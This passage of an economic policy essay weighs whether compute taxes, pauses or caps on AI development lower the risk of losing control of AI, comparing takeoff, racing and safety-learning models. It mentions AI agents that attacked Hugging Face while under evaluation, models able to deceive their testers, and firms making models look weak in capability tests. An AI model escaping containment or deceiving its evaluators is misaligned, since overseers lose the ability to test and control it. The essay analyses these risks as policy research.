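| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 15.9 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

Waiting stops reducing risk at month 15.9 of 18. About two thirds of the danger still lies ahead at that point, so there is still much for new knowledge to protect against. But even after accounting for what researchers have learned, the model already in use is by then about 34 times as dangerous to keep running as the model in use at the start.

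A mistimed delay can add a lot of risk. By Gan's formula, a 12-month pause beginning at month 17 would raise the risk over the whole takeoff period from 75 to about 90 percent. A government that taxed compute only after a frightening incident could make this mistake, because by then the models might be dangerous enough to make waiting harmful.

How late a delay can come and still lower risk depends on what developers do while they wait. Waiting lowers risk until month 16.7 if they move their capability-research compute into safety, but only until month 14.8 if they give all their compute to customers. Gan also reruns several rules under ten versions of the safety technology. Minimum shares of compute for safety research and customers, which apply from the beginning, lower the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. Making developers use old models for research, which delays them late, has effects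 ranging from a 12-point increase in risk to a 36-point decrease.

Supporters of late delay might reply that the danger continues after the takeoff period, so late learning protects against more than the model includes. That could justify a pause at month 17, for example, but only if the period after takeoff added about 1.5 to the cumulative hazard, more than the 1.39 from the entire full-speed takeoff.

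A more practical reply is that developers could withdraw their most dangerous model or restrict its use during the delay, which would lower the risk of waiting. A tax wouldn't require this, however, and a company paying more for its chips may be reluctant to withdraw its best product.

### Dangers that do not come from AI

These calculations count only the risk of losing control over AI, but a delay also prolongs exposure to other catastrophic risks. The forum essay *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* points out that a superintelligence could reduce most other risks, so delaying it could increase the danger from technologies such as synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology. Its rule of thumb is that delay tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined.

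That rule leaves out how quickly AI is getting safer. If nobody learns anything, delay adds to the total risk however dangerous AI is. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a 2021 model by Damon Binder that takes the speed of learning into account. Humanity launches a superintelligence once, at a date of its choosing. Until then it faces a background hazard *h* from everything else. The launch at date *t* succeeds with probability *p*(*t*), which rises as safety work continues, and success ends the background danger. The chance that everything goes well is therefore

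e^(−*ht*) × *p*(*t*)

Waiting shrinks the survival term at the rate *h*, but it also raises *p* as safety improves. Waiting is worthwhile as long as *p* grows at a proportional rate higher than *h*, and the best launch date is when the two rates are equal.

Suppose a launch today has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and each year of safety work cuts that chance by a tenth. Waiting one year lowers it to 45 percent and raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, a proportional gain of 10 percent. If the background hazard, the chance of catastrophe while waiting, is 0.1 percent a year, that gain far outweighs the added risk. Later years gain less because there is less danger left to remove. The yearly gain falls to the level of the background hazard when the launch risk reaches *h*/(*h* + *r*), where *h* is the background hazard and *r* is the rate at which the launch risk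 falls (0.105 for a tenth a year). Here that is a launch risk of about 0.9 percent, which takes 38 years to reach. The total chance of catastrophe, from the launch or from the wait, is then about 5 percent.

If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the best launch date comes after 17 years, with a launch risk of 9 percent and a total risk of 23 percent. Waiting the full 38 years would raise the total risk to 32 percent.

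Background danger is therefore a good argument against very long delays but a weak one against a one-year delay. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause raises the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 25 to 60 percent. Other dangers would cancel that gain only if they had a 58 percent chance of destroying civilization within the year. If safety research were much less productive, with a yield of 0.01 a month, the pause would raise the chance only to about 28 percent, and a 12 percent chance of destruction from other dangers would cancel the gain. Someone who thinks a month of research removes almost no danger could still oppose a year's delay on these grounds.

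### Growth as a way out of danger

Binder's background hazard may be too simple, because technology changes the dangers people face. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes the chance of a catastrophe over the whole future is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version of the argument begins with a hazard rate that depends only on the level of technology. Some levels are dangerous, perhaps because many people can engineer pathogens, and others are safer because vaccines protect against those pathogens. Civilization passes through each level once. Total risk is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up across levels. Faster growth therefore lowers total risk by shortening the time spent at dangerous levels.

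In this model, slowing down can never help. If technology eventually makes the world safe, delay keeps people in the dangerous period for longer. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping altogether also makes catastrophe certain eventually, because a constant hazard, however small, adds up without limit. The paper gives the example of a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

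This simple model doesn't explain why advanced technology should become safe, so the paper adds a government that can give up some consumption to lower the risk. Consumption equals *A* × *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 1, and the hazard is proportional to *A*^α × *x*^β, with β greater than α. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and the government halves *x*, people consume as much as before and the hazard falls by half. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk can then rise at first and fall later, a pattern the paper calls an "existential risk Kuznets curve". With faster growth, the safer period comes sooner.

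*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds the condition that risk falls unless something, such as a lack of coordination, prevents people from acting on their wish for safety. Companies racing to develop AI are a clear example. According to a forum *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad also objected to an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, arguing that it made consumption the source of the risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their newer model withstands his criticism.

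The assumption that matters most for a tax is that the hazard depends on technology alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which safety tools and policies improve over time at a pace nobody can speed up. Technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, and the hazard is (1 + *t*)^*k* × (1 + *t*)^(−2). When *k* is below 1, the total hazard is 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.5, the total is 2 and the chance of survival is 14 percent. Slowing technology to *k* = 0.25 raises that chance to 26 percent. Speeding it up to any *k* above 1 makes the total infinite and the chance of survival zero.

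That counterexample, in which safety progress is exogenous, is the case supporters of a uniform tax have in mind. The paper also limits its main result to an acceleration that affects every sector equally, and accepts that speeding up vaccines while discouraging dangerous pathogen research may do more good than changing the pace of all technology. A tax on AI compute would slow one technology and leave most others alone. The paper's argument is stronger against slowing all technological progress, and it would also be stronger against an AI tax if safety knowledge turns out to depend on better AI.

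Even in the simple model, a short halt adds a little risk. Stopping all progress for a year means spending one more year at today's hazard rate. If that rate is 0.1 percent a year, the halt adds 0.001 to the cumulative hazard.

Slower growth can also be safer in the model when the danger comes from the act of developing technology, which Gan calls step hazard. According to a passage in the revised paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), bringing risky experiments forward leaves the total danger unchanged if each one is equally risky at any speed. But if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, faster growth is more dangerous. For example, if it rises with the square of the pace, taking twice as long over the same experiments halves their total danger. Gan's model leaves out this benefit of delay because its step hazard doesn't depend on speed. According to the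 revised paper, the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

### Counting the lives of people alive today

In Bostrom's model, delay makes launching a superintelligence safer, but people go on dying of ordinary causes while they wait. About 62 million people die each year, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a patient who will die without the operation.

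His calculation takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes these people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch that kills everyone with probability *x* raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent.

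Bostrom then supposes that people can choose when to launch, while safety work gradually lowers the risk. In each year of waiting, a person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* is the rate at which the launch risk falls. This is nearly the same as Binder's formula, but it uses each person's chance of dying instead of humanity's chance of extinction.

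The table shows the best delay under Bostrom's two life expectancies, assuming that the launch risk falls by the same percentage each year.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk today: 20 percent | Launch risk today: 50 percent | Launch risk today: 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | none | 14 years |
| 5 percent | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
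| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom reports that when the risk today is low, it is best to launch at once, or after a couple of months if safety is improving extremely fast. When the risk is higher, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety is improving slowly. If the risk is extreme and safety never improves, it is best never to launch.

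Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the risk soon becomes so small that further delay has little benefit. When it is slow, the ordinary deaths during a year of waiting outweigh the reduction in risk. Intermediate rates of progress favour the longest delays, because each year still removes a worthwhile amount of risk but the work takes many years.

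The date also depends on other assumptions. Discounting the value of future years by 3 percent a year makes people more willing to wait, because the centuries they hope to gain count for less. Expecting a better life after the launch makes them less willing to wait.

Bostrom's model supports the case for a tax more than its conclusion suggests. If the launch risk were 75 percent and fell by a tenth each year, the best delay would be about 13 years. Waiting one year would raise the average life expectancy of people alive today from 350 to about 445 years. His reasoning counts against a year's delay mainly when the risk is already low or safety work does little to reduce it.

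The main objection to the person-affecting view is that it gives no weight to future people. In a choice between now and never, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is, on this view, equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have descendants. If future generations matter, the gamble is even worse.

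Bostrom presents the person-affecting view as one perspective among several and leaves an analysis that counts future people for later work. He cites his earlier finding that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautions that anyone choosing a date would also have to consider other important factors. A defender of his approach could add that voters and governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

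The best launch date depends heavily on whose lives are counted. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's assumptions favour waiting about 9 years, until the risk is 19 percent. Binder's approach, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, favours waiting 38 years, until the launch risk is below 1 percent. Under either approach, a tax that added one year of delay would lower the risk and be worth the wait.

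## The case that safety knowledge follows capability

The calculations that favoured waiting, including Binder's, assume that safety improves by the same proportion every year, whether or not AI models improve. Bostrom drops that assumption later in his paper. He thinks researchers will learn about AI safety much faster once they can study very strong models and use them as assistants. If he is right, a tax that delays those models also delays most of what researchers will learn about safety, and they would learn little in the extra months before the models arrive.

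Before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a term Bostrom deliberately leaves undefined), researchers can study its weaker predecessors and develop techniques that seem likely to carry over. They can't test those techniques on AGI itself, because nobody yet knows what algorithms and architecture it will use. Felipe Calero makes a similar argument in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026). He says preparation does the most good in a *critical window*, the range of capability just short of the dangerous one, where researchers can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones. There they can also build *model organisms*, AI models they deliberately give a fault so they can study it.

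Amodei partly agrees. He thinks extra time was worth little in 2023, but he considers today's models good enough to learn from. Calero doesn't say whether today's models are inside the critical window, and he expects people to be unsure even when models are inside it.

### Learning that needs time and learning that needs models

Some safety knowledge comes with the calendar, and some comes only with stronger models. Nobody can find out how a model behaves when it is able to deceive its testers until such a model exists. The stock of safety knowledge when developers reach capability *F* is then

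*S*(*F*) = *q* × *t*(*F*) + *C*(*F*)

Here *t*(*F*) is the month in which developers reach that capability, *q* is the knowledge that each month adds regardless of which models exist, and *C*(*F*) is what researchers learn because models that capable exist. A uniform tax that delays every milestone by *D* months adds *D* to *t*(*F*) and does not change *C*(*F*). Knowledge at each milestone therefore rises by *qD*, and the delay multiplies later hazard by e^(−*qD*).

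If half of Gan's monthly yield of 0.086 follows capability, a 12-month delay adds 12 × 0.043, or 0.52, to safety knowledge and multiplies later hazard by about 0.60 instead of 0.36. In Gan's scenario, the risk falls to 57 percent instead of 40. The table gives results for other splits. Gan did not calculate these figures, which extend his formula, and nobody has measured the split.

| Share of learning that follows capability | Later hazard multiplied by | Risk after a 12-month delay (75 percent without it) |
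|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 40 percent |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 48 percent |
| Half | 0.60 | 57 percent |
| Three quarters | 0.77 | 67 percent |
| Nine tenths | 0.90 | 72 percent |
| All | 1.00 | 76 percent |

On Gan's figures, waiting at the start lowers the risk if each month of delay removes more than 0.17 percent of later hazard. A year's delay would therefore do harm only if more than 98 percent of safety learning followed capability. But if 90 percent did, the delay would achieve so little that opponents could reasonably call it useless.

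The formula treats *C*(*F*) as the lessons researchers pick up by reaching a level, however quickly they pass through it. If all capability-driven learning worked like that, delaying late would be no better than delaying early, since neither adds to *C*(*F*). The argument for delaying late must instead assume that researchers learn more from a month with strong models than from a month with weak ones. Calero has this in mind when he says the aim is to spend as much time as possible doing useful work inside the critical window.

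A uniform tax is badly suited to that aim because developers reach the window later but cross it just as fast. Calero says a useful slowdown has to make developers take longer to cross the window instead of delaying when they reach it.

### Bostrom's two phases

Bostrom includes this faster learning in a two-phase model. Phase 1 is the time until AGI is technically ready, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before full deployment. He expects a "safety windfall" in Phase 2 because researchers will have the real system to study. They can run it in constrained environments, probe how it fails, adjust it directly and use it for safety research. They solve the easiest problems first, so progress slows as the pause goes on.

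| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5 or 10 percent |
| Phase 2a | 0.3 years | 70 percent |
| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25 percent |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5 or 10 percent |
| Phase 2d | No limit | 2 percent |

At these rates, the first 3.6 months of the pause remove 30 percent of the launch risk, and the next year removes a quarter of what is left. A pause of 1.3 years therefore cuts the risk by 48 percent. Before AGI, when the risk falls by 5 percent a year, the same cut would take nearly 13 years. If the launch risk is 50 percent, a year's pause straight after AGI arrives lowers it to 28.5 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for an extra year before AGI.

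Bostrom then looks for the pause that gives people alive today the best prospects, and often finds that it lasts 3.6 months or 1.3 years. At those points a burst of progress ends, and further waiting is no longer worth the ordinary deaths it involves. He also considers what people should do if they could shorten Phase 1. If AGI is ten years away, the launch risk today is 50 percent, and safety improves by 5 percent a year until then, the best plan is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means skipping the ten years, building AGI at once and pausing for 1.3 years.

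At a risk of 80 percent with AGI five years away, hurrying no longer pays, and the best pause after AGI lasts 2.2 years.

In Bostrom's model, the advice to hurry comes from counting ordinary deaths. If only the risk of catastrophe matters, an extra year before AGI always helps, because it lowers that risk by 5 or 10 percent. He assumed these rates to illustrate a pattern and offers no measurements for them.

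Bostrom's rates can be converted only roughly to Gan's scale, because Bostrom's percentages apply to the chance of disaster at launch and Gan's to hazard. A fall of 5 percent a year becomes a yield of 0.0043 a month, a twentieth of Gan's. With that yield, a year's delay at the start of Gan's scenario would lower the risk only from 75 to 74 percent. Bostrom's rate for the burst just after AGI arrives becomes 0.10 a month, close to the 0.086 that Gan uses from the beginning. Gan's scenario in effect assumes that researchers are already learning almost as fast as Bostrom expects them to after AGI.

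Bostrom and Gan also disagree about how dangerous it is to wait once a very strong model exists. In Bostrom's model, an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, and people who wait face only the usual causes of death. In one variant he doubles the death rate to allow for a more dangerous world, and the best pauses get somewhat shorter. In Gan's model, a strong system is dangerous for as long as it exists. If researchers learn at the burst rate of 0.10, waiting one month at month 15 of Gan's takeoff period would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.054, about fifteen times as much as waiting a month at the start with a yield of 0.0043. Waiting one month at month 17, at the same burst rate, would increase cumulative hazard by 0.12.

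So the plan works only if developers can safely contain a very strong model while they study it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time, which suggests that containment can fail during testing.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a poorly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later pause that would help. Regulators may produce "safety theater" that slows useful applications without addressing the real risks. Developers may move their work to less cooperative countries or into secret programmes, and an exemption for national security would push the work towards the military. A short pause may also become a permanent ban.

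Several of these dangers apply less to a tax, which slows work without stopping it and needs no end date. The danger of acting too early still applies fully, as does the danger of an *overhang*, the unused compute and better algorithms that developers can exploit all at once when a restriction ends. Calero points out that if developers enter the critical window during this catch-up, they cross it faster than they would have without a slowdown. He adds that a slowdown of several years might reduce demand for chips enough to slow hardware progress too, so the overhang would grow more slowly.

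Bostrom thinks the least risky pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates current leads at a few months. A uniform tax would keep this option open by preserving the developer's lead, but wouldn't lengthen that lead. Bostrom doesn't recommend for or against a tax. He mentions data centre taxes as an example of a policy that people may propose for other reasons but that would also slow AI.

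### Testing when a pause does the most good

Gan tests the claim by placing a 12-month pause at different dates in the takeoff period. During the pause, the developer moves its capability-research compute to safety, and afterwards it follows the rest of its original path a year late. Across cases, the safety yield either stays constant or triples by the end of the takeoff period, and researchers either keep all their early knowledge or lose half of it as models change. Gan rescales the hazards so that the risk at full speed is 75 percent in every case.

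| Safety yield by the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A tripled yield doesn't by itself justify any delay in pausing, because an immediate pause already adds 2.23 to safety knowledge and removes 89 percent of later hazard. By month 9.2, the models have covered only 18 percent of the capability range, so the yield has risen by just 22 percent. A pause at that point removes about 93 percent of later hazard. By Gan's formulas, the extra protection lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.05. But going without protection for the first nine months adds about 0.11, and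 holding a more dangerous model while waiting adds another 0.03.

When half the knowledge also fades, a pause at month 9.2 protects the last and most dangerous models better than an immediate pause, multiplying their hazard by 0.21 instead of 0.33. But waiting gains only 3 points, and an immediate pause still gives a developer more than nine tenths of the best possible benefit. The loss of early knowledge matters far more than the date of the pause, since it lowers the value of an immediate pause by about 15 points.

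A slower takeoff strengthens the case for a late pause. When Gan stretches the full-speed takeoff period to 36 months, the best time to start the pause is still month 0 if researchers keep all their knowledge. If they lose half of it, the best start moves to month 21.3 with a constant yield, which gains about 1 point over starting at month 0, and to month 26.1 with a tripled yield, which gains about 6.

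A promise to keep the monthly hazard below a ceiling can also require a late pause. In the case with a tripled yield and half the knowledge lost, a 12-month pause keeps the hazard below a ceiling of 0.15 a month only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Earlier pauses fail because the knowledge gained during them fades before the final models arrive, and later ones fail because the hazard has already passed the ceiling. The best permitted pause starts at month 13.5 and lowers the risk by 43.2 points, slightly less than an immediate pause, which would exceed the ceiling.

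However, every row of Gan's table starts from a yield of 0.086, which assumes that researchers learn quickly from the first month. People who think early months are nearly worthless dispute that assumption. If a month of research at the start added only 0.01, and the hazard at each date stayed as it is in Gan's scenario, a month of delay at month 12 would beat one at the start only if the yield had risen to about 0.024. At month 15 the yield would have to reach 0.06, six times its starting level. A yield that triples over the whole capability range would fall short at both dates, reaching only 1.4 times its starting level by month 12 and 1.7 times by month 15.

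A low starting yield therefore means that early delay helps little, but it doesn't make late delay more useful. Late delay is better only if learning speeds up very sharply before the models become too dangerous to hold. Bostrom's burst would be sharp enough if it began around month 15, but Gan's gradual tripling wouldn't be.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists have studied a related question, how fast to adopt a technology whose harms nobody fully understands. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) sort this work by how people learn about the harms. They class Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) as a model of learning by waiting, in which knowledge grows with time. They class Gans's *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) as a model of learning by doing, in which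 knowledge comes from using the technology.

Whether slower use of AI reduces harm can depend on how people discover its faults. Suppose an AI model has a fault that appears once in ten billion uses, and people use the model 100 million times a day, so the fault appears about once every 100 days. If people can discover the fault only by seeing it happen, halving use doubles the expected time to the first failure but prevents none of the failures that come before discovery. If researchers will instead take 400 days to finish a test that detects it, regardless of use, halving use cuts the expected number of failures before then from four to two.

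These two papers are about adoption, though, while a compute tax is meant to delay development. They are also about knowing whether a technology is harmful, which differs from the safety knowledge that makes it less harmful. Finding out that a model is dangerous lowers the risk only if developers then fix it or stop using it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo put both ways of learning into one model. A company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. It learns about the harms as it scales up and as time passes, and some harms may appear only after a large system has run for long enough. The company cares less than society does about bad outcomes, or gains more from good ones. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how far the company's interests diverge from society's, and wants the policy that does best in the worst case.

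The best policy in this sense is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the scale of the technology that can rise over time but never fall. How fast it rises depends on what the regulator has learned so far. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology directly. A company that chooses to stay below the cap is keeping the option of stopping if bad news arrives. Society benefits from that caution too, so the regulator has no reason to push the company to go faster. If the technology has a finite number of levels, this is also the only policy that both has the best worst-case guarantee and is one the regulator would never want to change later.

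In an extension, Koh and Sanguanmoo let the harms themselves fall over time, for example through AI safety research. They assume that larger systems are at least as hard to make safe as smaller ones. Bostrom and Calero expect larger systems to be easier to make safe, at least near the critical window, so the proof doesn't cover their case.

### What this means for the design of a tax

If researchers learn more about safety from stronger models, a slowdown is more useful later, but a constant tax slows developers most at the start. Calero notes that companies will pay more for compute as AI becomes more valuable, so a fixed rate slows them less and less. He sees one advantage in this, because letting capability grow reduces the overhang somewhat.

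He also rejects a flat tax on tokens as a way to lower catastrophic risk. The danger comes mostly from more capable models, not from wider use of existing ones, so the tax wouldn't target it. The tax might slow development indirectly by cutting the revenue that companies invest in research, but a government couldn't control that effect well.

Calero instead wants to restrict the compute that companies use for research and development, which he estimates at about ten times what they use for final training runs. Each company would face a hard cap on this compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on the size of any single training run. The tax would start above a threshold that spares small companies and get steeper towards the cap. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely. He intends the caps to address misalignment and catastrophic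 misuse, where harm may arrive suddenly, and the progressive tax to address social harms that grow smoothly. He also proposes a tax on deployment that rises with the model's capability, to slow job losses.

Someone who wanted to slow frontier development at a late stage could still adapt the idea by raising the tax on research compute as models improve. Companies would then have a reason to do as much research as possible while the tax was low, which could bring dangerous models sooner. They would also have a reason to make their models look weak in the tests that set the rate. Calero admits that measuring capability for tax purposes is hard even when companies don't manipulate the tests.

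Koh and Sanguanmoo's results favour a cap over either tax. To give their guarantee regardless of the company's interests, a policy must let the company scale up to the cap without a net charge, so a tax that slowed it below the cap would lose the guarantee. Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experimentation, in a setting where companies learn only by scaling up. Both papers rely on a regulator that knows enough to choose the limit well, and neither describes a race between companies.

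A cap that responds to evidence has an advantage over any fixed schedule of tax rates. Bostrom adds safety tests to his two-phase model, with a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. In one case, with AGI five years away, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average launch risk from 20 to 17 percent. In another, with AGI already available, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15 to 17 percent, which is better on balance for people alive today but worse for anyone concerned only with catastrophe.

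Calero accepts that a full pause is better than a gradual slowdown if the danger arrives suddenly, if researchers learn almost as well from weaker models, or if no test gives warning that the dangerous models are near. Amodei believes researchers already learn almost as well from weaker models. If he is right, a tax that delayed every milestone equally would work well.

If the condition fails, the taxes and caps that suit Calero's argument no longer affect developers equally. A progressive tax costs the companies with the most compute more, and Calero concedes that company-level caps would constrain only the leaders. A measure meant to allow more time near the dangerous models could therefore also make the race closer by letting rivals catch up.

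## The case that competing developers use up the safety gain

In the earlier calculations, a developer returns to its old pace after a delay. Competing companies might not do that. If a year of safety research has made the next models less dangerous, going fast is less risky for each company, and all of them may choose a faster pace than before.

### How much danger a racing developer counts

In his racing paper, Gan puts three developers into the takeoff period described earlier, each with its own models and compute. Each developer picks one research share and keeps it throughout, while safety research stays at its usual 5 percent of compute.

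A developer's stake at the end has two parts. One is the value of its business, *B*, which it has regardless of who leads the market. The other is a prize, Π, which only the market leader wins. If any developer's models cause a catastrophe, all developers lose their stakes.

Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against a given rival by e^κ, where κ, the *contest sensitivity*, is 0.075. A developer that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three finish together.

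Suppose *N* developers are equally far along and one of them considers finishing a month later. Let *V* be the fall in cumulative hazard when the whole industry takes a month longer. Each developer accounts for 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so one developer's delay lowers the shared hazard by only *V*/*N*.

The developer pays for the month in two ways. It receives its stake later, which costs a fraction *r* of it, the monthly discount rate. Its chance of winning, *p*, also falls by κ*p*(1 − *p*), which is κ(*N* − 1)/*N*² when everyone is level. Multiplying that by the prize and dividing by the developer's expected stake, Π/*N* + *B*, gives a loss of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total stake. The developer accepts the month if

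*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

or, multiplying both sides by *N*,

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent a month and π at one half. With three developers, the right-hand side is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent a month. A racing developer will accept a month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

A common rule sets one research share for everybody, so it delays all developers equally and none loses any chance of the prize. The industry counts all of the hazard that a month's delay removes, and it accepts the delay if *V* is at least *r*, which is 0.25 percent. That is a thirty-third of what the racing developer requires.

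Developers in Gan's model race this fast only because the prize depends on speed and the danger is shared. If the prize didn't depend on speed, they would use 0.33 percent of their compute for capability research. If each still competed for the prize but counted all the hazard its own research adds, they would use 3.1 percent. With both effects, they use 50 percent, and the risk is 75 percent. The common rule cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent.

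Nobody has measured κ, the contest sensitivity. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half of their compute on capability research, calculated that *V* is 8.3 percent a month at that share, and chose the κ that would lead them to spend half. The 8.3 percent therefore depends on the assumed speed of the race as well as on the takeoff model.

### How much of the gain developers give back

In the main scenario, *V* rises with the research share, because faster developers reach the dangerous models with less safety knowledge. Developers speed up until *V* reaches 8.3 percent. If safety knowledge then makes future models less dangerous, a month of delay removes less hazard and *V* falls below 8.3 percent. Each developer then gains by speeding up, so they all do until *V* returns to 8.3 percent or they run out of compute.

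Gan measures this response at the same five safety yields as before, with the contest unchanged.

| Safety yield per month | Risk if developers keep to 50 percent research | Research share that racing developers choose | Risk in the race | Part of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 86 percent | 95 percent | 89 percent | no gain |
| 0.086 | 75 percent | 50 percent | 75 percent | starting point |
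| 0.108 | 63 percent | 61 percent | 66 percent | 26 percent |
| 0.129 | 51 percent | 78 percent | 59 percent | 34 percent |
| 0.172 | 32 percent | 95 percent | 44 percent | 29 percent |

If safety research were 25 percent more productive and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall by 12 points. But developers speed up, which cancels 3 of those points. The speedup never cancels more than about a third of the gain in these cases, so better safety research still lowers the risk.

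Developers also race harder when safety research is less productive. If the yield is 25 percent below the main scenario's, researchers learn so little from a month of delay that *V* never reaches 8.3 percent. The developers then go to the upper limit of 95 percent research, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk reaches 89 percent. Racing developers hold back only if a month of delay would remove enough danger. It removes little if researchers learn slowly and also if little danger remains, so a dangerous field can race as hard as a safe one.

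The table changes how fast researchers learn, whereas a tax gives them more time to learn at the same rate. Gan doesn't calculate what racing developers do after a delay, but his formulas give an answer. Suppose all three developers wait 12 months at the start while safety research continues. Their odds of winning the prize depend only on the gaps between arrival dates, so the odds don't change and the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent. But the hazard at every later level falls to 36 percent of what it was, and *V* falls in the same proportion, to 2.9 percent at the old research share. No share brings *V* back up to 8.3 percent, so all three go to the 95 percent limit.

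They then finish the takeoff period in 14.6 months instead of 18, recovering 3.4 of the 12 months. The risk falls from 75 to 46 percent, but would have fallen to 40 percent at their old pace. Competition therefore uses up 6 points of the 35-point reduction, about a sixth. After a two-year wait, competition would leave the risk at 21 percent instead of 18.

The loss is this small partly because the developers run out of compute to move into research. But real developers probably wouldn't go as far as 95 percent. In the model, developers care only about their stake at the end, so they lose nothing by abandoning their customers. Real companies need customer revenue to pay for chips, so their response would be weaker than in this calculation.

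### A charge that would slow the race

A fixed delay leaves each developer with the same reason to hurry once the delay is over. A charge on arriving early would change that reason. Gan does not propose one, but its size follows from his racing condition. If finishing a month earlier costs a developer a fraction *c* of its stake, the developer accepts a month of delay when

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* − *c*

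Developers should stop where a common rule would, at *V* = *r*. Substituting *r* for *V* and solving for the charge gives

*c* = (*N* − 1)(*r* + κπ)/*N*

With three developers, this is two thirds of 4 percent, or about 2.7 percent, of a developer's final stake for each month it finishes earlier. A developer with a 1 trillion dollar stake would pay about 27 billion dollars for finishing a month sooner. If it finished at month 18 instead of month 69, it would forfeit about three quarters of its stake.

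The charge has to stop at month 69. If the reward for arriving later continued past that point, developers would wait forever, because each is sure to keep its business even if it loses the prize. The calculation also assumes that the developers are identical, that a tax authority can tell when each one has arrived, and that *V* rises with the research share. A tax on compute would only approximate such a charge, because it depends on how much compute developers use rather than when they finish.

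The common rule's pace may also be the wrong target, because it maximises the developers' combined stakes and leaves out both the services that customers lose and the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A government that weighed these could want a faster or a slower pace. A charge of about half the size, 1.25 percent a month, would bring the developers to 8 percent research and a takeoff period of about 29 months, with a 49 percent risk. That is a delay of close to a year, and developers would have no reason to make up the lost time.

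The charge would achieve much less if it applied to only one company. When one developer in Gan's model slows to the common rule's pace alone, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which safety progress does not depend on what the firms do, as supporters of a uniform tax assume. Each firm can develop at any speed between 0 and 1 and can change its speed at any time. A *safety threshold* rises at a constant speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm is above it, a catastrophe can end both firms' profits, and the hazard either stays constant or rises with the leading firm's distance above the threshold.

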